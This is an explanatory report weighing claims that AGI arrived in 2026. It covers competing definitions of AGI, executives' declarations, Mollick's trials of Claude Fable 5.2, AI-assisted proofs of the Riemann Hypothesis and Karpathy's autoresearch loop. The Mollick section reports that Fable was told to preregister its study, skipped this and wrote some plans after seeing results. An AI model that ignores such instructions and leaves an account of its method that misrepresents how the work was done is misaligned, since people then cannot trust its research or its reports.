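# Has AGI Arrived? Whether Recent AI Systems Are Transformative or Incremental, and How a Threshold Could Be Recognised

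## What do "AGI", "transformative" and "incremental" mean?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system that matches people across most cognitive tasks. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, has had AGI as a stated goal since at least 2018. In September 2026, after OpenAI released its GPT-6 Astra model, the company's president, Greg Brockman, said he thought AGI was here, and Jensen Huang, who runs the chip maker Nvidia, said it had arrived. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither named a definition or a test.

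The claim that AGI has arrived is hard to check because researchers and companies use the term to mean several different things. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes AGI as a family of related concepts, and attributes much of the apparent disagreement about when it will arrive to differing definitions.

### Models, agents, harnesses and benchmarks

A language model is a program that learns from a vast amount of text to predict the next word in a passage. Musser explains in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that this narrow training task can produce broad ability because good prediction requires grammar and a lot of knowledge about the world. A chatbot is a language model that people use through a chat window.

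An agent is a language model that can act through tools, such as a web browser or a programming environment. It works through a task in many steps without waiting for a person at each one. CBS News' *As AI dominates conversations, here are key terms to know* gives sending an email and booking a reservation as examples. Engineers call the software that connects the model to its tools a harness. The harness also gives the model its instructions and any notes from earlier steps.

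The same model can do much better on a test in one harness than in another, so it is unclear whether the test measures the model or the whole system. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) compare crediting the model with the harness's contribution to concluding that a person has become more intelligent because someone gave them a calculator. They still prefer to test the whole system, partly because companies often don't disclose how its parts fit together.

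The tests are mostly benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. Science News' *As AI advances, the meaning of artificial general intelligence remains murky* likens them to student exams. Like a student who has already seen the questions, a model whose training text included them can get a high score that means very little.

### Where the term came from

Mark Gubrud first used the phrase "artificial general intelligence" in a 1997 paper on nanotechnology and international security. METR's *AGI*, a briefing from a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, quotes his description of systems that "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed" and could stand in for human intelligence in almost any industrial or military operation.

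The phrase was later coined again, independently. Ben Goertzel, in *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, recalls that he and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on AI with broad, human-level abilities and thought their working title, "Real AI", was too controversial. He emailed friends for ideas, and Shane Legg, who had once worked for him and later co-founded DeepMind, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel dates this to "2002 or so", while Burnell and colleagues, including Legg, say 2001. They also disagree about whether the book came out in 2005 or 2007. Goertzel learned of Gubrud's paper only years later.

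The word "general" in AGI was a reaction to programs that did only one thing, such as Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov. Some researchers wanted to return to building broadly capable machines. Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?* describes how the term's meaning then narrowed. Early ideas of these machines included physical skills. In 1970, Marvin Minsky expected one that could grease a car, and a later test required a robot to walk into a stranger's house and make coffee. But software improved faster than robots, which kept struggling with doorknobs and laundry, and the common definitions dropped physical skills. AGI came to mean mastery of cognitive tasks, and then roughly what a person can do at a computer with an internet connection.

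### Four definitions and what would pass

OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable ...". On a plain reading, a system qualifies if it beats people at more than half of the work the economy pays for and needs little supervision. Benjamin Todd, in *Do we already have AGI?*, reads the charter more strictly: for almost any job, an employer would have to prefer the AI to a person. The charter doesn't settle which reading is right, or whether the work includes plumbing and nursing. *Our principles* (Altman, 2026), a newer statement of the company's aims, keeps AGI as the mission but doesn't define it. Others have tied the term more directly to money, and METR lists two such definitions: $100 billion in profits and world economic growth of 10%.

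Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, sets a far higher standard for AGI. In an interview with Kantrowitz (2026), *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI’s Next Breakthroughs*, he asked for a system that can "exhibit all the cognitive capabilities humans can, and I mean all". The system would have to come up with a new theory of physics, as Einstein did, not just solve a hard equation. It would also have to create a new genre of art and have the physical intelligence of elite athletes. Kantrowitz suggested that this sounds more like superintelligence, but Hassabis disagreed because Einstein did his work with an ordinary human brain. That answer is fair, but the standard has the odd consequence that no single person who ever lived would meet it, since even Einstein did not also create a new genre of art. In January 2026 Hassabis thought such a system was five to ten years away.

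His own laboratory had published something more graded. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Position*, a paper better known as "Levels of AGI", rate systems on two scales at once. Generality is how wide a range of tasks a system can handle. Performance is how well it does them, measured against people who have the relevant skill, so that an AI's English prose competes only with that of adults who are literate and fluent in English. The scale runs as follows:

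- Emerging: equal to an unskilled person, or somewhat better
- Competent: at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults
- Expert: at least the 90th percentile
- Exceptional: at least the 99th percentile
- Superhuman: better than everyone

A calculator or a chess computer can perform very well and still be narrow. A general system's level is the one it reaches on most non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. Morris and colleagues rated the chatbots of 2023 as "Emerging AGI". They think their "Competent" level fits most older definitions of AGI, and they place the definition in OpenAI's charter two levels higher, at "Exceptional". So one person may use "AGI" to mean a system that matches the median skilled worker, while another means one that matches the top one per cent. The paper leaves two large gaps because it doesn't specify the tasks or the share of them a system has to pass.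 Morris and colleagues guess only that the share will be very high and probably not 100%.

Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, tried to fill gaps like these. They count a system as AGI if its "cognitive versatility and proficiency" are at least those of a well-educated adult, and they take their list of abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a map of human cognition that psychologists built from a century of test results. The map gives ten domains. Each is worth 10%, and a total of 100% is AGI. Their scores for two OpenAI models came out like this:

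| Domain (10% each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| Total | 27% | 57% |

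These scores are now out of date, and newer models would need to be tested again, but the uneven pattern is the lasting point. GPT-5 got full marks in mathematics and zero for storing new memories, a combination that rarely occurs in people. Researchers call this unevenness jaggedness, and a single total hides it. The total also depends on how the abilities are weighted. Hendrycks and colleagues chose equal weights to reward breadth, and different weights would have given a different number. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which scores families of AGI definitions against one another, finds that this definition also doesn't specify whether good performance in response to prompts is enough.

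Side by side, the four look like this:

| Definition | People compared | Tasks that count | What passes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI's charter | People in general | Economically valuable work | Outperforming them at most of it, with high autonomy |
| Hassabis | The greatest scientists, artists and athletes | Every cognitive ability, plus physical skill | All of it |
| "Competent AGI" in Morris and colleagues | Adults with the relevant skill | A wide range of non-physical tasks | The median or better on most tasks |
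| Hendrycks and colleagues | A well-educated adult | Ten cognitive domains | A score of 100% |

Burnell and colleagues at Google DeepMind have since proposed testing systems on their own list of ten faculties, including attention and social cognition, and comparing the results with those of a representative sample of adults with at least the equivalent of a high-school education. This produces a profile with no pass mark. They think even a system at the 99th percentile on all ten would need further scrutiny before anyone drew conclusions.

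### One system, several verdicts

A hypothetical system called Clerk does accounts, contracts, programming, insurance claims and nearly all other desk work better than the people who hold those jobs now, and it works for weeks at a time without supervision. In this example, desk work also makes up most paid work. Clerk's one gap is that nothing that happens on the job changes the model inside it. The model starts every morning from the same state, and the harness supplies a file of notes about the day before.

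Clerk is AGI under OpenAI's charter but not under the definition of Hendrycks and colleagues, because its zero for long-term memory storage caps its score at 90%. A defender of Clerk might argue that its file of notes is a memory. Hendrycks and colleagues would probably disagree, because they want to measure underlying abilities and are wary of workarounds, but Burnell and colleagues, who test the whole system, might well agree. Clerk is probably "Competent" or better on the DeepMind levels, unless the tester requires it to learn new skills for itself. Hassabis would fail it because it has no body and has never produced a new theory.

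The verdicts could also be reversed. If the model had a lasting memory and the abilities of a well-educated adult, but no professional knowledge of fields such as accountancy or law, it could score 100% on Hendrycks and colleagues' test and fail the charter's. They acknowledge this, saying that their test is for human-level AI, not "economy-level AI", and they don't offer it as a prediction of how much work machines will take over.

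### How large, and how fast

None of these verdicts settles how much Clerk would change the world, which is what "transformative" and "incremental" describe. jasmi.news' *agi (disambiguation)* quotes Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, describing "transformative AI" as AI that brings about a transition comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. "Incremental" refers to modest improvements to what existing tools already do, such as a spelling checker that catches a few more mistakes.

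Transformative AI need not be AGI. Todd's example is a system that is superb at scientific research but can't do most other jobs. A general system also won't necessarily have large effects. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) restates a common view that a technology changes a whole society only if it keeps improving, spreads throughout the economy and leads to complementary inventions. If the law kept Clerk out of offices, it could pass every laboratory test and still change very little. Morris and colleagues would still call it AGI, because their levels rate what a system can do, not whether anyone uses it.

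People who care about effects still keep returning to the human level because a system that can do nearly everything a worker does is, Todd argues, closer to an addition to the workforce than to a tool that makes a worker more productive. Todd also argues that such a system might speed up the invention of everything else if it can do research. Whether the human level marks a real boundary is a separate dispute.

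A slow change can still be a large one, but people arguing about AGI constantly confuse speed with size, and hear "it's happening gradually" as "it isn't a big deal". Steam power helped to drive the industrial revolution, which is the yardstick in the definition of "transformative", yet nobody living at the time could have named the year it arrived. Thomas Newcomen's engine was pumping water out of a coal mine in 1712, James Watt patented his much better design in 1769, and the first public steam railways opened in the 1820s.

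Electricity, the more popular comparison, is harder to classify. It took decades to spread and changed daily life almost everywhere. But Todd ranks electricity, computers and the internet below the industrial revolution because economic growth stayed at about 2% through all three. Someone who looks at how people live might rank electricity higher. A claim that AI is "as big as electricity" may therefore mean that it is transformative or something less, depending on what the speaker measures.

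Clerk could also be transformative either gradually or suddenly, depending on whether firms took thirty years or eighteen months to reorganise themselves around it. The faster change would give workers and governments far less time to adjust. People in the actual debate hold both expectations. Todd thinks AI able to do nearly everything humans do could pack a hundred years of scientific progress into ten. The jasmi.news essay also treats AI as very important, but predicts that the outside world will look basically the same the day after some company declares AGI as it did the day before.

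## Who says AGI has arrived, and on what grounds?

In the first months of 2026, before Brockman and Huang's similar statements in September, several people argued that AGI already existed. They did so on different grounds, which need separate treatment because an objection that defeats one may not apply to another.

### The arguments of early 2026

The simplest argument, which the novelist Robin Sloan made in January 2026, is that generality is enough for a system to count as AGI. A language model can draft a lease, explain a poem and repair a program, whereas Deep Blue could only play chess. This sets a very low bar, because generality shows that a new kind of program exists but not how good it is at anything. The chatbots of 2023 were general in this sense too, and Morris and colleagues rated them only as "Emerging AGI".

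Chen, Belkin, Bergen and Danks went further in an essay in *Nature* in February, arguing that AI systems already show human-level intelligence and that such intelligence doesn't require perfection. The second point is hard to dispute, since people make mistakes, forget things and know almost nothing about most subjects, and nobody concludes that they lack general intelligence.

The philosopher Edward Feser objected that the essay defines neither intelligence nor how to detect it. If he is right, this is a serious gap, because good exam results might show intelligence or might only show that exams can be passed without it. A defender could answer that people credit each other with intelligence every day without a definition. That works for people because their abilities tend to occur together. Someone who can do calculus can almost certainly also remember this morning's conversation. GPT-5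 scored full marks in mathematics but zero for storing new memories, so we can't safely infer a language model's other abilities from one of them.

"AGI is Here", a February post on the discussion forum LessWrong, argues instead that today's systems meet what people meant by AGI years ago. Todd answers that they still fail the prominent definitions. These claims could both be true if the standard has risen since. But people meant different things by AGI, and some of the old meanings, such as Minsky's machine that could grease a car, were harder to satisfy than the new ones.

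Investors and executives tend to argue that a system is AGI if it can get the job done. Sequoia, a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies, made this argument in its essay "2026: This is AGI". Huang did too, when the podcaster Lex Fridman asked him about an AI that could start, grow and run a technology company worth over a billion dollars. Huang thought such an AI was already possible, but he conceded that the company might be a simple app that became hugely popular and soon folded. He put the chance of 100,000 such agents building Nvidia at zero. With these concessions, he is claiming only that an AI could produce one lucky product, which is far less than running a company.

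### The September declarations

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, and Brockman ended his briefing for reporters with the slogan quoted in the title of Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*. He put the claim itself more carefully, saying that he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI and leaving users to decide for themselves. According to the Australian technology magazine Information Age, he also predicted that in a couple of years people would date the creation of AGI to "about this time", and perhaps to this model.

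This argument relies on people recognising in retrospect that AGI had arrived. It has some merit, because people usually date large changes afterwards, as they did with steam power. But a guess about what people will think in 2028 isn't evidence in 2026, and nothing anyone observes before 2028 could count against it.

Brockman gave one concrete ground, that Astra can operate a computer, filling in forms and working through spreadsheets and web pages, often at superhuman speed. But it also fails often. In OpenAI's own figures, which AGI Society collected a week later, Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a benchmark of computer use, and 41.4% on another called AutomationBench. An office worker who failed at more than a quarter of their tasks would need a lot of supervision, even if they were very fast.

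Huang's post the following Monday that "AGI has arrived" drew quick replies. Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the AI institute at the University of New South Wales, told Information Age that he would eat his hat if nobody found trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. This is a good objection to the claim that Astra has matched every human cognitive ability, but a weak one under a definition like that in OpenAI's charter, because a system could fail a child's puzzle and still outperform people at most paid work.

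Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, doesn't believe that Astra is AGI, because there is no stable definition or measurement to judge it against. Taken strictly, this reason supports only the weaker conclusion that nobody can say whether Astra is AGI. She also objects to the charter's standard, because what counts as economically valuable depends on wages, regulation and what a society chooses to reward.

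Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of claims about language models, answered Huang with a test that he and the policy researcher Miles Brundage had proposed earlier. It consists of ten very different tasks, and they said that success at eight would be strong evidence of generality. The advantage of this test is that they set the threshold before Astra existed, so neither critics nor enthusiasts can move it now.

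AGI Society published the most systematic reply on 10 September. It compared Astra's results with tests proposed over several decades, from Alan Turing's imitation game to recent benchmarks, and found that no test is generally accepted. Astra had no direct result on many of them. For the imitation game, in which a machine tries to pass as a person in conversation, the comparison relied on evidence from earlier GPT models. The reply also warned against pooling the achievements of different systems. A laboratory might have a system for every task without having one system that can do them all. OpenAI, for example, had just announced a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, but an unreleased model produced the argument and Astra only helped to formalise and verify it.

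Both men who made the September declarations had money at stake. OpenAI was worth more than $852 billion and was preparing to go public, and Walsh thinks it needs to "achieve" AGI to keep raising funds. Nvidia sells the chips that AI companies rely on and is a major partner of OpenAI. These interests don't make the claim false, but they are a good reason to ask for the definition and the test that neither man supplied. Shortly before the declarations, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had instead called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term", said it was "sort of" here, and thought declaring it would have no significance. He preferred the phrase "continuous ramp of superintelligence", which is about as bold a claim.

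### Mollick's tests of Claude Fable 5.2

Ethan Mollick, a professor of entrepreneurship who writes about using AI, defines AGI as an AI that matches the majority of human experts at "most intellectual tasks you can do with a computer". He admits that this leaves out physical work, dealing with other people and most actual jobs, in which using a computer is one task among many. On 9 November he described the results of giving a series of hard assignments to Anthropic's new model, Claude Fable 5.2, which he had been using since before its public launch.

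Some of them went almost perfectly. When he asked for the most impressive thing he could share with his readers, that single prompt produced a short film with a twist ending, made entirely in code. He also asked Fable to turn a tiny USB keyboard into a game console. He knew of no public instructions for doing this, so Fable read the code of the keyboard's two existing apps to find out how the lights and the knob worked, then wrote six games that worked the first time.

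In the messier business assignment, Mollick wanted a company that would make at least $20,000 a year and take no more than 20 minutes of his time each month. Fable screened 22 ideas and chose a service that would tell equipment salespeople which park and water projects local governments were planning, before they went out to bid. Fable read the public agendas of 201 city and county governments to write the service's first issues. Mollick would have been impressed if a team of his MBA students had handed this in at the end of a semester. Fable estimated that the business had a 20% to 40% chance of success.

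But he stopped the experiment before launch because he worried that customers would get something poor for their money. Fable's plan depended on some infrastructure that was supposed to be easy to create but didn't exist yet. The test therefore shows that Fable can plan a business, but it's still unknown whether Fable can run one, which was the assignment.

Mollick next asked Fable for a website recreating a notoriously hard literature course that the poet W. H. Auden taught at the University of Michigan in 1941. Fable covered all 35 major works on the syllabus and annotated the poems with what Auden had written about them elsewhere. Mollick checked the result himself and with other AI systems and found no major errors, but he did find problems of taste. The first version was accurate but joyless, and the next was a children's game that made visitors ring bells. Fable also explained the rhythm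 of poems with great confidence, but its explanations left out what Auden had said about them. It fixed each problem in minutes, but only after Mollick pointed it out.

The last assignments were academic research. Fable had to find an open question in the study of entrepreneurship, publicly register its hypothesis and methods in advance, find the data and write the paper. It found that registrations rose by about 17% when Colorado cut the fee for registering a company from $50 to $1, and fell by about 17% when the UK raised its fee from £12 to £50. Later records of business activity showed no comparable change, so the extra companies probably did little. Mollick thought the design was clever and, on a first read, better than he would expect from second-year doctoral students.

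The paper also ran to 182 pages, because Fable answered every criticism with a new analysis and never cut anything. Nobody has fully checked the results. Fable was explicitly told to register the study but never did. It kept its plans inside the project and wrote some of them after seeing earlier results. Mollick mentions this briefly, but it may be the most serious failure, because researchers register their plans so that they can't fit the hypothesis to the data afterwards. A second project, a study of plots in 1,186 stories from around the world, went more smoothly.

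Mollick's verdict was "almost" AGI, or "Jagged AGI". He had used the second phrase in April 2025 for OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5, in a passage quoted by Willison (2025). He meant then that the models were superhuman in some areas and so unreliable in others that it often took an expert to know which was which. He says the gaps in Fable are no longer simple errors or invented facts, which makes them harder to describe.

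His tests are informal. He chose the tasks, ran most of them once and judged the results himself. Half a dozen assignments also can't establish anything about "most intellectual tasks". Still, as a professor of entrepreneurship, he is well placed to grade a business plan, and he reports the failures along with the successes. Replication is expensive. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Downes (2026) found the demonstration convincing but couldn't afford to run the model for more than a few minutes at a time.

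In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Zvi Mowshowitz reports a similar gap in a competing model, GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in late November. He says it solves extremely hard problems but has great difficulty working out what the user wanted. Altman conceded at the launch that OpenAI had more work to do on making its models "nice to work with".

### The mathematical proofs

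On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann Hypothesis, the most famous open problem in mathematics. Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859 that all the zeros of the zeta function, whose inputs are complex numbers, lie on a single line, apart from some well-understood ones. The position of the zeros controls how the prime numbers are distributed. Yates (2026) explains in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* that the hypothesis means the primes never stray too far from their expected frequency, and that mathematicians have proved hundreds of results that depend on it being true.

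The result was the latest in six months of mathematical advances by AI. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* traces them from May, when an OpenAI model resolved one of Paul Erdős's conjectures about distances between points, through Navier–Stokes in September, to October, when OpenAI released 706 results at once. One of these was a weaker relative of the Riemann Hypothesis. Jonathan Keating, a mathematician at Oxford, says in Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge* that he had never expected to see even that proved in his lifetime, and that the proof of the full hypothesis was "several orders of magnitude more shocking".

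Forecasters were just as surprised. The forecast on Metaculus was still 2035 the week before, and the mathematician Terence Tao had recently suggested that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050.

#### How far people have checked the Riemann proof

Alpöge published no ordinary paper. He released about 17 million lines of code in Lean, a programming language in which a mathematician can write an argument so precisely that a computer can check every step. Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) appeared the next day, and it certifies four things:

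- The statement is right. Mathlib, the shared library of mathematics in Lean, already contained the Riemann Hypothesis in a form that experts had vetted.
- The code compiles. Dozens of people ran it without errors.
- The code proves that statement and not some other one. Two independent tools compared the final theorem with Mathlib's version and found an exact match.
- The logic is valid. Several checking programs, written in different programming languages, accepted the proof, and two of these programs come with formal proofs that they can't accept a false one.

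Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* reports that Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo repeated the checks and also found no errors. The proof could now be wrong only if all the programs had undetected faults that let the same mistake through. That is a much stronger guarantee than a new proof usually has, even after a year.

Human understanding of the proof is far behind. Alpöge says he released the argument before he had mastered the mathematics around it, and Brian Conrad of Stanford called it "frankly completely outrageous" to publish a proof one doesn't fully understand. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for a solution, requires publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians. Its president, Martin Bridson, says in The Week's *What does AI’s proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?* that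 the institute hasn't decided what to do, because it wrote the rules before AI could produce such a proof.

Some critics think the gap in understanding disqualifies the result. De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, argue that a proof has to be something people can share and learn from. That may be a good argument about what mathematics is for, but it doesn't cast doubt on the truth of the theorem. The objection may also soon stop applying. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) reports that Luke Sernau and collaborators have already cut the proof to about 76,000 lines, less than 0.5% of its original length, and that readable explanations are beginning to appear.

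#### What Alpöge did and what Claude did

The work took about six weeks. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a note in which Alpöge says that he set the direction. He wanted to combine two ideas that already worked together in a simplified setting, and he steered Claude to the right full-scale counterpart of that setting. After that, he says, Claude "far outpaced" him.

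He gives one example. Mathematicians long ago proved a version of the hypothesis for a different kind of number system, using an argument that depends on multiplicity, which means counting the same zero several times. Whole numbers have no obvious equivalent, because it would require something like differentiating them, as one differentiates a function. Claude proposed imitating multiplicity with a long chain of theta lifts, which are operations that turn one highly symmetric function into another. It suggested √X steps for a sum over the first X numbers. Alpöge thought this one line would make other mathematicians fall out of their chairs.

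So people contributed the choice of approach, and Alpöge, who made that choice, had unusual expertise. He had won a prize as the leading young research mathematician in the United States, and after graduating from Harvard he had said that he dreamed of solving this problem. Steven Strogatz of Cornell, quoted in Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?*, compared the pair to a skilful jockey on a very fast horse.

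An earlier attempt raises some doubt about whether Claude would have reached the result without Alpöge's guidance. Anthropic describes a case in which Claude was asked to resolve the hypothesis and couldn't, though it produced a lesser result about the zeta function as a by-product. But Alpöge used an unreleased version of Claude, so a better model might explain the difference equally well.

Money is also a consideration, because Alpöge works for Anthropic and announced the proof the day after the company's shares began trading. This has no bearing on whether the proof is correct, since outsiders checked it with their own software. But it could affect the account of who did what, which comes from Alpöge. Hindustan Times' *The Most Famous Problem in Math Was Just Solved by AI* reports that Anthropic declined to comment on that account.

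Alessandro Maria Masullo, an independent mathematician in Rome, had also worked on a proof for almost 12 years without AI, and his draft of more than 900 pages came out within hours of Alpöge's announcement. Conrad, who supervised Masullo's doctorate, finds it credible and sees no major gaps, but Masullo says it isn't ready for submission. If it holds up, one person working alone could prove the Riemann Hypothesis, and Claude's proof would be striking mainly because it took six weeks.

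#### The other November results

The Riemann proof is the best checked of the month's results, and it would be a mistake to extend its certainty to the rest. Those that VentureBeat describes in most detail compare as follows:

| Result | How far people have checked it | What people contributed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A step towards defining the Standard Model of particle physics on a grid of points (15 November) | Lean versions accompany the proof; major questions remain open | Nathaniel Craig, a physicist visiting OpenAI, supplied the strategy; GPT-6 Astra led the detailed work |
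| The Riemann Hypothesis (20 November) | Several independent programs accept both the proof and its statement; peer review is far behind | Alpöge chose the approach and steered Claude |
| Two proofs that the complexity classes VP and VNP differ, one each from Anthropic and OpenAI (23 November) | Lean accepts the proofs; only AI readers judged whether Anthropic's formal statements match its claims | Claude wrote Anthropic's paper; the division of labour is otherwise unclear |
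| A quantum theory of gravity in empty space (25 November) | No verification; physicists are contesting it | Venkatesa Chandrasekaran, a Stanford physicist who also works at OpenAI, developed it with Astra |

Lean checks that each step of a proof follows from the last, but it can't check that the final theorem means what its author thinks it means. The statement of the Riemann Hypothesis was in Mathlib before anyone proved it, so a program could compare that statement with the one proved. Anthropic had no such existing statement for VP versus VNP, an algebraic analogue of the better-known P versus NP problem, so Lean would accept a flawless proof of a slightly wrong statement.

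The same caution applies to OpenAI's October release. McBurnett (2026) reports in *After the heroes* that he downloaded all of its Lean proofs and confirmed that they were internally consistent, but he admits that he understood none of them. On 20 November, Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University also announced a stronger solution to the Navier–Stokes problem than OpenAI's, but the Riemann news almost completely overshadowed their announcement.

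#### From mathematics to general intelligence

Yates thinks people will look back on the Riemann proof as the moment they realised that AI had overtaken them in perhaps the hardest of all mental endeavours. Even if he is right, AI would have overtaken them in only one endeavour. The proof also wouldn't meet Hassabis's Einstein standard, because Riemann had already posed the question in 1859.

People disagree mainly about how far the ability carries over to other tasks. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about advanced AI for decades, expects the methods behind the proof to make AI very good at anything with a definite test. Understanding AI suggests instead that models might solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding. The economist's argument in *How Low-Dimensional Is Intelligence?*, published on Overcoming Bias, also supports the doubters. People who are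 good at mathematics tend to learn other hard things easily, but that may be true only of human brains. AI may have improved fastest at mathematics and programming because a computer can check the answers, and most jobs have no such check.

Mollick's tests fit this explanation quite well. The keyboard games either worked or didn't, and Fable got them right the first time. It had no test for whether the poetry course was dull or the 182-page paper was too long, and it caught neither problem. But a joyless website that takes minutes to fix is a much smaller failure than Walsh's eight-year-old suggests, and the business plan impressed a professional marker even though no program could have marked it. Yudkowsky and the doubters also agree more than they seem to, since his prediction covers only tasks with a definite test. They disagree about how much human work can be given one.

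## What do automated research agents do, and how large are their improvements?

An automated research agent proposes changes, runs experiments, reads the results and decides what to try next. Training language models suits such an agent because a program can measure how well each new model predicts text it was not trained on, without a person having to judge whether the result is interesting.

The best-known example is autoresearch, which Andrej Karpathy, a founding employee of OpenAI who later ran AI at Tesla, released in March 2026. He built it from nanochat, his small code base for training a chatbot from scratch. Five months earlier, in remarks that Willison quotes, he had said that coding agents were, on balance, no help with nanochat.

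### How autoresearch works

The public version runs in a loop:

1. A person writes an instruction file in plain English. Karpathy's tells the agent what to do, what it must not change and when to stop, as Kahn explains in *The Karpathy Loop* (2026).
2. The agent edits a single training file of about 630 lines. It may change anything in that file, including the design of the network and the optimizer, which is the rule for adjusting the network as it learns. It may not touch the separate file that prepares the data and computes the score, so it can't do better by making the test easier.
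3. The edited file trains a new model for five minutes on one GPU, the type of chip that does most AI computing.
4. A program gives the model a single score, its validation loss, which is its prediction error on text held out from training. Lower is better.
5. If the score beats the best so far, the agent keeps the change and builds on it. Otherwise it restores the previous version.
6. The agent returns to step 2 and carries on without asking anyone.

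The score is in bits per byte, and a byte of English text is roughly one letter. A score of 1 means the model typically gave the correct next byte a probability of one half. In one overnight run in March, which reused some earlier findings, an agent lowered the score from 0.998 to 0.970, just under 3%.

*karpathy just turned one gpu into a research lab*, on Garry's List, calls the five-minute limit the "quiet genius" of the design because it puts every kind of change on the same footing. A bigger network and a different optimizer each get five minutes and the same test. However, the agent can keep a change that speeds up the first five minutes even if it would do harm over several hours, and it will discard a change that only helps later.

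### What the agent found in nanochat

For his main experiment, Karpathy ran a private version of autoresearch on a nanochat model with 12 layers, or successive stages of processing. gu-log's *Agents Can Tune Neural Nets Now* (2026) reports that the agent tried roughly 700 changes in about two days and found about 20 that lowered the validation loss. Running 700 five-minute experiments one after another would take about 58 hours, which is longer than two days, so either the private version worked a little differently or the figures are imprecise.

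Karpathy then applied the 20 changes together to a model with 24 layers. Their gains added up instead of cancelling out, and the result set a new record on nanochat's public leaderboard. The leaderboard measures how long eight GPUs take to train a model that beats GPT-2, OpenAI's model from 2019, on a combination of 22 tests called CORE. OpenAI originally needed 168 hours and about $43,000. The entries in nanochat's *Leaderboard* for early 2026 put the agent's contribution beside the human ones:

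| Date | Main change | Who found it | Hours | Time saved |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 29 January | Starting point | Karpathy | 3.04 | |
| 2 February | Less precise but faster arithmetic | Karpathy | 2.91 | 4% |
| 5 February | More text in each learning step | Karpathy | 2.76 | 5% |
| 4 March | A different collection of training text | A contributor, ddudek, and Karpathy | 2.02 | 27% |
| 9 March | About 20 changes from autoresearch | The agent | 1.80 | 11% |

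The agent's two days of work saved more time than either of Karpathy's February changes, even though he had already tuned the code by hand. But the saving came from about 20 changes, averaging around 0.6% each. The largest gain came from a person who suggested different training text. An agent in the public version of autoresearch couldn't have made that change because it isn't allowed to change the data.

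Most of the 20 changes seem to have been corrections and adjustments. The Bitcoin Street Journal's *Karpathy reports 11% improvement in nanochat's leaderboard time via autoresearch* (2026) mentions two of them. Karpathy had left out a multiplier in the attention mechanism, the part of the network that determines which earlier words matter most for predicting the next one. He had also applied no regularisation, which discourages extreme values, to a set of numbers that the model learns for each word. Both fixes are useful, and an expert had missed them, but neither is a new idea about how to build a language model.

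Karpathy admitted that without more specific instructions the agent tends towards something like tuning settings. For a second round he told it to look for inspiration in the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small model quickly. The agent did more tuning but also wrote new code, and training time fell again, from 1.80 to 1.65 hours. Two of the additions that helped, the "smear gate" and the "backout" connection, appear in *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*, a list of improvements that people had made to the speedrun in 2025. The agent therefore recognised that other people's ideas might help, rewrote them for a different code base and tested them, which is valuable engineering work but a different skill from having the ideas.

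### Lütke's two experiments

Tobias Lütke, who runs the e-commerce company Shopify, tried autoresearch on a model trained on the company's internal data. Kahn reports that, according to Lütke's post, autoresearch ran 37 experiments overnight and improved the model's performance by 19%. Nobody outside Shopify can easily check this, and such a large gain from so few experiments may mostly mean that the starting model had a lot of room for improvement.

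His other experiment is easier to examine because the code is public. Lütke ran a variant of autoresearch on Liquid, the software he created in 2005 for filling in web-page templates. Willison reports that the agent made 93 recorded changes in around 120 experiments. Together, the changes made Liquid 53% faster on its benchmarks, with 61% fewer requests for memory. Hundreds of people had already worked on Liquid over 20 years.

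The changes were small. In one, the agent replaced a general pattern-matching tool with a plain search for a single character, which cut the time to read a template by about 12%. In another, it stored the text versions of the numbers 0 to 999 in advance, which saved 267 conversions each time Liquid produced a page. Good programmers could understand these changes, but few would have the patience to look for dozens of them in software that already worked.

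Liquid also had 974 automated tests, and Willison thinks this kind of work depends on having them. The agent could use them to check immediately whether a faster version still produced the right output. Model training has no equivalent test, because the score varies from one run to the next even when the code stays the same.

### Selection from noise

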